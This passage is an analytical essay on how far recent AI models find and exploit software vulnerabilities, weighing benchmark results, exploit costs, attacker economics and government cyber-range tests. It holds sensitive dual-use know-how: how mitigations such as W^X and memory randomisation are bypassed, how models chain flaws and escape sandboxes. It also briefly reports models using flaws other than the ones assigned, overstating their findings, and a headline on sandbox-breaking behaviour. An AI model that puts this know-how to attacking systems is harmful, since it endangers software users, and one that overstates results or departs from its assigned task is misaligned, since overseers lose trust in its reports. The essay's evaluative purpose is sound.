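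This supports part of Hotz's argument. If a very small model can spot an overflow that sat in FreeBSD for 17 years, the overflow was probably never hard to find, and it probably lasted because nobody looked properly at that function. But this doesn't help him show that the danger is exaggerated, because no one can withdraw GLM 5.1 or GPT-OSS-120b from the people who have downloaded them, whereas Anthropic can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. If Fort and Provos are right, Anthropic overstated how exclusive its model's ability to find flaws was and understated how many people could soon do the same.

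### Counting FreeBSD's advisories

AISLE later compared how many FreeBSD flaws it and Anthropic had each found. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and Colin Percival, who leads its release engineering, said that AI had found the issues behind six of them. According to Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, the advisories credit three to AISLE, two to Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", and one to a researcher at Calif. Fort counts three for each side by adding the file-server flaw to Anthropic's total, although its advisory came out on 26 March.

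The count is weak evidence about cheap models. AISLE's three advisories came from its commercial system, which draws on a range of models and was operated by a security researcher, Joshua Rogers. The count also gives every advisory equal weight, though the most serious of AISLE's three flaws let a malicious machine on the same local network take control of a computer, while the file-server flaw let anyone on the internet take over a server. The count also depends on how quickly FreeBSD dealt with each report, since both companies had more waiting. Fort says he is not claiming to match Mythos at writing exploits.

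Anthropic had reported none of the flaws that AISLE found in FreeBSD, although it had searched the system with its best model. Six advisories are far too few to estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between the two lists, but they suggest that FreeBSD had plenty left.

AISLE's position has also changed. In April, Fort described the detection of flaws like the FreeBSD one as commoditized. In July, his colleague Ondrej Vlcek argued in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that discovery is not becoming a commodity, because everyone can find the same flaws with public models and the valuable flaws are the ones only one party can find. Both claims can be true if easy flaws have become cheap to find and hard ones have not. The first claim was also a reason not to wait for Mythos, and the second a reason not to rely on public models without AISLE. In October, Vlcek, Fort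 and a colleague announced that AISLE was joining Cohere, which develops its own language models.

### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

A small model that usually misses a flaw may still find it over repeated runs, depending partly on how often it succeeds. The hacker known as LiveOverflow tested this idea for Hacktron, another company that sells automated code review, in *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*. The test used oauth2-proxy, a widely used program that makes people log in before they reach a website. A Hacktron researcher had earlier used Claude to find two flaws in it that let strangers past the login. LiveOverflow ran eight models through the company's pipeline, most of them about ten times, and counted how often they found each flaw.

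Opus 4.6 found the first flaw in all seven of its runs and the second in five, at about $79 a run. GPT-5.4 nano found the first flaw in one run out of ten, at $2.80 a run. If each run has an independent one-in-ten chance, twenty runs would cost $56 and find the flaw at least once about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20), which makes the small model better value on this measure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found the two flaws in nine and ten runs out of ten respectively, for under $4 each, though LiveOverflow suspects that Hacktron had unintentionally tuned its prompts to that model.

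The costs don't include checking the findings, because LiveOverflow stopped each run before the validation stage. One run of nano produced about 78 findings and one run of Opus about 260. Twenty runs of nano would therefore produce about 1,560, many of them duplicates, and a person or a program would have to sort through them. Hacktron itself found that large models did this more accurately when the flaw was complicated.

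Repeated attempts also help only when the failures are due to chance. The first of the two flaws is dangerous only when oauth2-proxy works alongside another web server, and among the prompts LiveOverflow looked at, only the successful ones explained that setup. A model that doesn't know about the setup will keep judging the code safe however many times it runs, because the code is safe as far as it can tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed this flaw in all ten of its runs.

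LiveOverflow limits the argument to ordinary applications, which he puts at 99 per cent of the market, and accepts that browsers and operating system kernels may need the strongest models. Hotz's post left out roughly the same distinction, between "most software" and Anthropic's examples.

Even on ordinary web software, the strongest model does not always do best. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a common flaw in which a website fails to check who is asking for a record. In the library's case, a member might change a number in the web address and see another member's loans. Mythos placed 15th of 17 in the share of these flaws it found, although a high proportion of those it reported were real. An open-weight model did better on both measures and cost $4.29 a run. The comparison was not quite even, because Semgrep graded Mythos's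 answers by a different method and had it look for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

### What a stronger model adds to the search

Epoch AI, a research group that doesn't sell security tools, reviewed the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found it unclear how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The organisations that used Mythos disclosed far more serious vulnerabilities that spring, but they also spent far more on searching, helped by Anthropic's credits. Epoch thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

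If that is right, the difference is larger than it sounds, as the table of false reports shows. Two models might catch the same nine flaws out of ten, but checking the false reports would take about two weeks for a model that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sound functions and five months for one that wrongly flags 2 per cent. A test of whether cheaper models find the same flaws would not distinguish between them.

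Defenders benefit most from having fewer false alarms to check. False alarms matter much less to an attacker who has some way to tell which leads are real.

The most reliable way to tell whether a reported flaw is real is to try to exploit it. Epoch attributes some of Mythos's low rate of false alarms to its skill at exploiting flaws, and Provos required a working demonstration in his workflow because reading code without running it produced so many false positives. Evans calls a working exploit an "oracle" because a model that has one can ignore whatever else it has imagined about the code. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, but a model that is good at exploiting flaws needs much less help finding them.

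## Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit

The student in the library example only crashed the booking program. Reading borrowers' addresses would have taken her much more work, and the main argument against Hotz is about that work. According to this argument, flaws may be plentiful and easy to find, but attackers lacked the skilled labour to turn them into reliable attacks, and AI now does that work in hours.

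Before AI, turning a vulnerability into a working exploit often took weeks. The exploit developers whose records Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days per exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

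### Why a crash is not yet an attack

The makers of operating systems and browsers assume that some flaws will get through, so they build in defences that make flaws hard to exploit. One defence moves a program's contents to a new place in memory every time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. If there were 500 possible places and every wrong guess crashed the program, the attacker would probably crash it hundreds of times before guessing right, and somebody would notice. A second defence, called W^X, lets the computer either write to a stretch of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. This stops an attacker from sending in instructions disguised as data and having the computer run them. A third puts a secret number next to the space for incoming data and halts the program if the number changes, as it would if someone entered an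 over-long name in the library program. Browsers also run web pages' code in a sandbox, a compartment with very little access to the rest of the computer.

Because of these defences, a single flaw is often not enough. It may let an attacker read memory but not change it, or change it without knowing what is there. Attackers therefore chain several flaws, and Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four to take over a Linux machine. Chains are hard to build because every step has to be reliable. If four steps each work 90 per cent of the time, the chain works about two times in three, and each failure may crash the target and alert its owner.

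Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that create friction from defences that are hard barriers. Friction makes an exploit tedious to write, which worked because skilled people have limited time and patience. A model has no such limits, so the researchers expect these defences to weaken considerably. They expect hard barriers, such as W^X and randomising the kernel's location in memory, to remain important.

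The second example is an odd choice, because the same article describes Mythos Preview repeatedly getting past that shuffling. Usually it used another flaw that leaked the kernel's location, and in one case it used an address that the kernel exposes by design. Attackers also have a well-known way around W^X. They chain together instructions already in the program, as the FreeBSD exploit did. "Hard" therefore seems to mean that an attacker needs something besides patience, often another flaw. Such a barrier is strong only if suitable flaws are scarce. If Hotz is right that they are plentiful and easy to find, even the hard barriers protect less than Anthropic suggests.

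### Anthropic's own tests

The best-known figures come from an experiment on Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment and came close in 29 more attempts.

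The 181 successes came from repeated attempts on one set of flaws, so they don't represent 181 separate flaws. The target was also a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the sandbox or the browser's other outer defences, which a real attacker would have had to get past. Anthropic says its researchers, working with the model, did build one web page that could get from a visitor's browser into the operating system's kernel. It withheld the details because the flaws had no fix, so outsiders couldn't check the claim in April.

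In a second test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, across about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs, all fully patched. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but the earlier models had no successes at level 5, and each model had only one attempt per entry point.

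Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrator control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help. Anthropic published two of the exploits. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other, which chained two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both need a permission that most well-secured machines deny to ordinary users. For a few of the Linux flaws, the model referred to already published exploit write-ups, so some of its success may have come from memory.

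These Linux exploits work only for someone who already has an account or a foothold on the machine. Mythos Preview also found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layered defences. The model also failed to exploit a flaw it had found in the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' virtual machines apart.

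The model did take over a FreeBSD server remotely, but FreeBSD's defences around the flaw were unusually thin. The stack canary, a secret number used to detect overwritten memory, did not protect the faulty function, and FreeBSD does not randomise the kernel's location in memory. An independent company had already exploited the same flaw with Opus 4.6, though a person had to guide it. Anthropic's team says it might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if the model had not tried to exploit it.

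Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for remote attacks overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is the most direct evidence that the model replaces skill. However, it is an anecdote, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

### Outside benchmarks

In May two academic groups published harder tests. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. Each model received V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and had 300 turns to write an exploit with V8's own sandbox left on. Programs rather than language models did the grading, checking for 16 abilities that ranged from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's instructions. The table gives the number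 of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
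| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

The models on public sale could often trigger a flaw, but they almost always failed to get past the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did run its own code by exploiting one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex program as the harness, and The Decoder later reported two such successes on the public leaderboard. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws when it received coaching messages during the runs, fewer than without them, and on 21 across both sets of runs.

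Mythos Preview's 123 uncoached runs cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these against the version of V8 in use at the time. Lee and Brumley gave the models each flaw and its fix, so the $1,400 doesn't include the cost of finding the flaw. For these flaws, though, a human competitor would also have the patch.

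Mythos Preview's exploits were sometimes high quality as well. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public ones worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee, who had privately discussed the same approach with the developer of a public exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex.

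Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran its models on the other test, ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours per flaw and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it was told to use.

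Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by a fairly small margin on ExploitGym, where defences were off, and by a very large one on ExploitBench, where they were on. The two tests differ in other ways, but the results suggest that much of Mythos Preview's advantage came from getting past defences.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch thinks some people who saw no difference between the two models were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch calls Mythos Preview's improvement in exploiting flaws clearly large.

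### From a patch to an exploit

In June, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly a model can turn a newly published fix into an attack. They gave models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model saw the changed code but not Mozilla's security notice or the original bug report, and had no internet connection. It first had to crash the unfixed engine, then write an exploit that ran its own code.

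Mythos Preview crashed the engine for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and wrote working exploits for eight within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, crashed the engine for 11 and wrote two exploits. As in April, the engine ran by itself, so the exploits didn't have to escape a browser's sandbox.

The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Microsoft does not publish Windows' source code, so the models worked from compiled files, tools that partly reconstruct code from them, and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. According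 to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours. No other model produced such an exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close in several runs.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Microsoft's ratings are forecasts of what human attackers will do, so they may stop being a good guide to which updates can wait.

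Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialist expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. They did not test that claim, and experts built the test machines, prepared the compiled files and wrote the instructions. The public also could not buy the best-performing model in June. The study does show that once somebody has built such a system, turning each patch into an exploit no longer takes weeks of expert labour.

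### Models released since

In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. OpenAI's figures suggest that it took about two months. Its GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, Sol scored 73.5 per cent on ExploitBench, against 74.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 78 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5. These scores are the average share of 16 abilities that a model showed, not the share of flaws it exploited. Sol came with safeguards meant to refuse harmful requests, whereas Anthropic had relied mainly on restricting access.

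OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. On one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 per cent on it and Sol 11.5 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fall from 100 to 39 is a good reason to distrust any of these scores on old flaws, including Anthropic's. But Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the new test and used them in its exploits.

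OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, and gave it no hints. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had chained flaws together to escape the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain administrator access through the operating system's kernel. OpenAI has not named either product because users may still be running unpatched versions.

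An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports weaker results than OpenAI's. Astra met 86 of 226 security objectives on real software and devices, against 34 for Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. It exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine in a test where Irregular had switched off the sandbox. The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI gave the model more time and ran more copies, or because they mean different things by "hardened". At its best, Astra could do this work by itself, but Irregular's results suggest that it could not do so reliably.

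Both companies restrict the exploit-writing abilities of their best models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public gets a version of Anthropic's model, called Fable, that blocks requests to write exploits and passes them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote two Firefox exploits in June, when Anthropic had turned off its safeguards.

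### Exploits as something to buy

In January 2026, the independent researcher Sean Heelan, who has worked on automating exploits for years, published an experiment with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, models that came before Mythos Preview. He asked them to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, in six scenarios with various defences switched on. The models wrote more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, the hardest in about three hours for around $50. QuickJS is far smaller than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, which probably explains why models a few months newer still struggled with real browsers.

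Heelan argued that exploit writing was becoming industrial, meaning that an organisation's output would soon depend on how much computing it could buy rather than on how many hackers it employed. He thought a task could be industrialised if a model could search for a solution and a program could check the result, both without human help. Exploit writing fits well because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt on a test machine does little harm. Heelan was less sure that the work after a break-in could be industrialised, because a mistake inside a real network can expose the intruder, who may not get a second attempt.

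In November OpenAI tried something close to this on the Linux kernel. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, its agents listed 2,308 potential flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary user into an administrator. The project cost about $1.21 million, or $1,279 per exploit, including the search. Similar exploits have earned between $20,000 and $70,000 at hacking contests, so OpenAI valued its 948 at up to $66 million, but that valuation means little because nobody would pay contest prices for so many. The cost per exploit is much more useful, because it can be compared with the roughly $1,000 to $2,000 that Anthropic had spent in April on each exploit it published, for flaws it already knew about.

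Max Justicz, the robotics executive who found a serious flaw in software used by Ubuntu, told Fernholz he had spent only about $5,000 on subscriptions and computing to find several exploits.

### Which targets become worth attacking

A simple inequality shows why the price matters. For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth making if

expected gain > finding the flaw + writing the exploit + operating costs + legal risk

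The expected gain is the money a successful attack would bring in, multiplied by the chance that it works. Operating costs cover choosing victims, reaching them, staying hidden and turning what was stolen into money. Legal risk is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid the punishment.

Suppose a thief targets the forty libraries that never installed the booking program's update, and each break-in brings in $700 on average and costs $250 to carry out. Suppose each also carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of a punishment the thief would pay $100,000 to avoid, which adds $50 to the cost and leaves $400 per library. Working out the flaw from the published fix is a one-time cost of $1,000. Writing the exploit costs $22,000 if a specialist spends 22 days on it at $1,000 a day, or $2,000 if a model writes it at the price in Anthropic's Windows study. The table applies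 the same figures to two other programs, changing only the number of customers the thief can reach.

| Program | Customers within reach | Left to pay for the exploit | Profit if it costs $22,000 | Profit if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum ticket program | 5 | $1,000 | −$21,000 | −$1,000 |
| Library booking program | 40 | $15,000 | −$7,000 | $13,000 |
| Payroll program | 2,000 | $799,000 | $777,000 | $797,000 |

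The payroll program was already worth attacking and the museum's program still isn't, but attacking a program with between 8 and 57 customers within reach goes from unprofitable to profitable. An exploit costs the same to develop however many victims there are, so the attacker needs enough of them to recover that cost, and obscure software was safe partly because it had too few. The gain and operating figures are invented, and the Windows exploits did a different job from the thief's, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

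If flaws are cheap to find, as Hotz says, then writing the exploit used to be a larger part of the cost of an attack, and making it cheaper matters more. But his other main claim, about the law, suggests that cheaper exploits matter less. If the legal risk were $500 per library instead of $50, the thief would lose $50 on every break-in, and even a free exploit would not make the attack worthwhile. So cheap exploits should matter least where the police are good at catching hackers, and most to criminals in countries that leave them alone.

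The inequality leaves out the shortage of specialists. A gang whose one exploit writer needs 22 days per exploit could produce about 16 a year, and would use them on the payroll programs. Many smaller targets that would have been profitable went untouched because nobody had time for them. A model removes that limit, so the effect could be larger than the table suggests. The inequality also describes spies poorly, since they may value access to one journalist's phone at more than a thief could earn from it.

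The gain from an exploit is easy to measure for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money, because an exploit can take the money directly. Cheng and colleagues ran a simulation to test models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took the equivalent of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The total is weak evidence about contracts in general, because thieves had already found these 12 worth robbing.

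### Attacks that need no new exploit

Hutchins and Elze object that ransomware gangs mostly get in with stolen passwords or through old flaws. This objection fits the inequality, because an attacker with a stolen password spends nothing on an exploit, and cheaper exploits cannot lower that cost further.

The objection is weaker for the old flaws. An unskilled gang used to have to wait until someone wrote an exploit for one and sold it or gave it away. If a model can write one for about $2,000, a gang can choose a victim first, see which updates the victim has missed, and have the model write an exploit for one of those flaws. Measuring how often attackers do this would require records of real attacks.

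Defenders have less time to patch than they are used to. In the June study, the median Firefox fix reached users 19 days after it appeared in Mozilla's public code, even though Firefox updates itself. On Windows, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview produced all eight of its Windows exploits within six hours. Axios explains that companies delay updates because they test them first, since a bad one can crash their systems, and because many updates mean taking a system offline.

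N-days give defenders one advantage because the fix already exists. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. An organisation that installs updates within hours would remove most of the danger the June study describes. Hospitals and factories often can't, because their equipment has fixed maintenance dates or depends on the manufacturer for updates. Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. That would have prevented the memory error caused by the over-long name in the library's program, but not a password-reset page that accepts any answer.

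## What capability evaluations show

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one computer. An attacker who has taken over a library's unpatched web server still has to find the machine that stores borrowers' addresses, steal a password for it and copy the data out. ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't test these later steps, and both start from a flaw that someone else has found. Other tests cover the rest of an attack. People on both sides of the dispute quote the scores, often without asking which part of an attack a test measured.

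### What each kind of test measures

A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking puzzle. Its author builds a small system with a weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. In a puzzle based on the library's program, the flag might be in a note that only librarians can open. The player knows that the system has a weakness that can be exploited, whereas the student didn't know whether the booking program had one. A high score is good evidence of hacking skill but weak evidence about whether zero-days are easy to find, because the author has already decided where the player should look.

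Other tests, such as CyberGym, measure whether a model can reproduce known flaws. For each of CyberGym's 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, the model reads a description of the flaw and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. If it read that the program accepts names of any length, for example, it could submit a very long name. A good score suggests that a model could help someone attack machines that have missed an update, but it has almost no bearing on Hotz's claim.

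Testing that claim requires giving a model a program and asking it to find what is wrong, without describing the flaw. Such tests are rare and hard to grade. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in real software, so a person has to check anything unexpected that the model reports. In June, Epoch AI found no test of finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the strongest models. The closest was a private Anthropic test, in which Mythos 5 crashed the target 80 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 61.5 per cent. In that test, Anthropic also graded the models on exploiting the flaws they found.

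A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model usually starts with some access to the network and a goal, such as stealing a database, and must move from machine to machine to reach it. Ranges are relevant to whether the labs exaggerate because they come closest to measuring what a model could do to a victim by itself. They provide little evidence about how hard zero-days are to find, because the builders normally plant the weaknesses and much of the work is stealing passwords, as ransomware gangs already do.

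### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, in some cases before their release. It has no product to sell, though it relies on AI companies for early access. Its test puzzles have four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a person would need to solve them. A data analyst with little knowledge of security should be able to solve the easiest, while the hardest, expert level typically requires ten years or more in the field. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert puzzles 73 per cent of the time. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

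AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The averages are stronger evidence that the model had improved, because they also count the attempts that fell short. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which ends with industrial equipment, Mythos Preview failed every time. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so we can't infer from these failures whether it could attack the equipment.

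The main caveat is that the network had no security team to notice an intruder and no software to block one, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also put the model inside the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

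This supports Anthropic on how much a model can do without a skilled person guiding it, a point Hotz did not address. But Anthropic had withheld the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and AISI's builders had put the flaws in The Last Ones themselves.

### From May to December 2026

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, members of Project Glasswing received this newer version. The April evaluation had therefore tested a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

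AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, using puzzles measured by how long a human expert needs to solve them. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, and AISI did not know whether they were exceptions. The estimates for long tasks rest on only six puzzles that take experts eight hours or more.

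In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, four months behind the leading closed models on puzzles and nearly seven months behind on ranges, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Later in July, evaluators from AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot then released the weights.

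Less than four months after Anthropic said it would withhold Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that sometimes completed the same attack. The gap with the leading American models was much wider in exploit writing. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20.

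AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research, and automatic protection on the machines. The builders planted no route through the network, and the model had to obtain the administrator's password data for the research systems without hints.

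On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy every time they completed a run.

| Model | AISI's report | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
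| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Some of the conditions helped the models. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected machines that they should have had to break into first. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The systems also lacked updates from September onwards, and no person was watching for intruders. However, nobody steered the models, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or human help could have improved the results.

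Zero Energy is harder to dismiss than The Last Ones. Because the range had no planted route, the models had to do their own research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments and built tools when they had none, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI built the range itself and still misjudged how long it would last, and it gains no customers from the result.

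Scores on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios have risen similarly. Epoch AI lists zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. By September, Irregular had reported 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

### The same skill for less money

In the spring, sceptics drew the opposite lesson from AISI's figures. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly two months ahead of the earlier trend in puzzle results, but the uncertainty was wide enough that both might have been on trend or several months ahead. On the expert puzzles, Resilient Cyber reports 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a little below the figure AISI had published in April. Those percentages fit 21 puzzles with five attempts each, in which case GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference too small to show that either model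 is better.

GPT-5.5 was also cheaper. If it was about as good as the model Anthropic was withholding, then that model was little more dangerous than one already for sale, whose release had caused no catastrophe.

The usual reply is that these tests do not measure what Anthropic had claimed was new. Solving puzzles and moving through a weak network are general hacking skills, and a model can be ordinary at both yet unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. ExploitBench supports the claim about exploiting flaws, since Mythos Preview used 18 of them to run its own code and GPT-5.5 used two at most. The best evidence on finding flaws comes from XBOW, a company whose AI agents test customers' websites by attacking them.

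*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports how XBOW, which had early access to Mythos Preview, tested it on open-source web applications, each frozen at a version containing a flaw that people had once found. A model had 80 actions, such as running a script, to demonstrate a working attack. Without access to the applications' source code, Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. When both models could read the code, it missed 55 per cent fewer.

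Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW compared the models by number of actions, but clear when it compared them by the amount of text they produced. Mythos Preview performed best when reading code. Yet all the models did worse without the live website than without the code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. (XBOW sells tests of live websites.) Ziegler also found that the model tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, so a company's count of the serious flaws its model has found may be too high.

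The reply is therefore right about what the puzzles leave out, but it doesn't refute the argument about money. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When XBOW compared models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was not the best, and Ziegler, citing Point Estimate, says that letting GPT-5.5 run for as long as it needs is often the better choice. The argument holds for the ordinary web flaws XBOW tests, but not for tasks that the cheaper model fails however many times it tries, which worried Anthropic most.

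### Fifty models and a Wi-Fi login page

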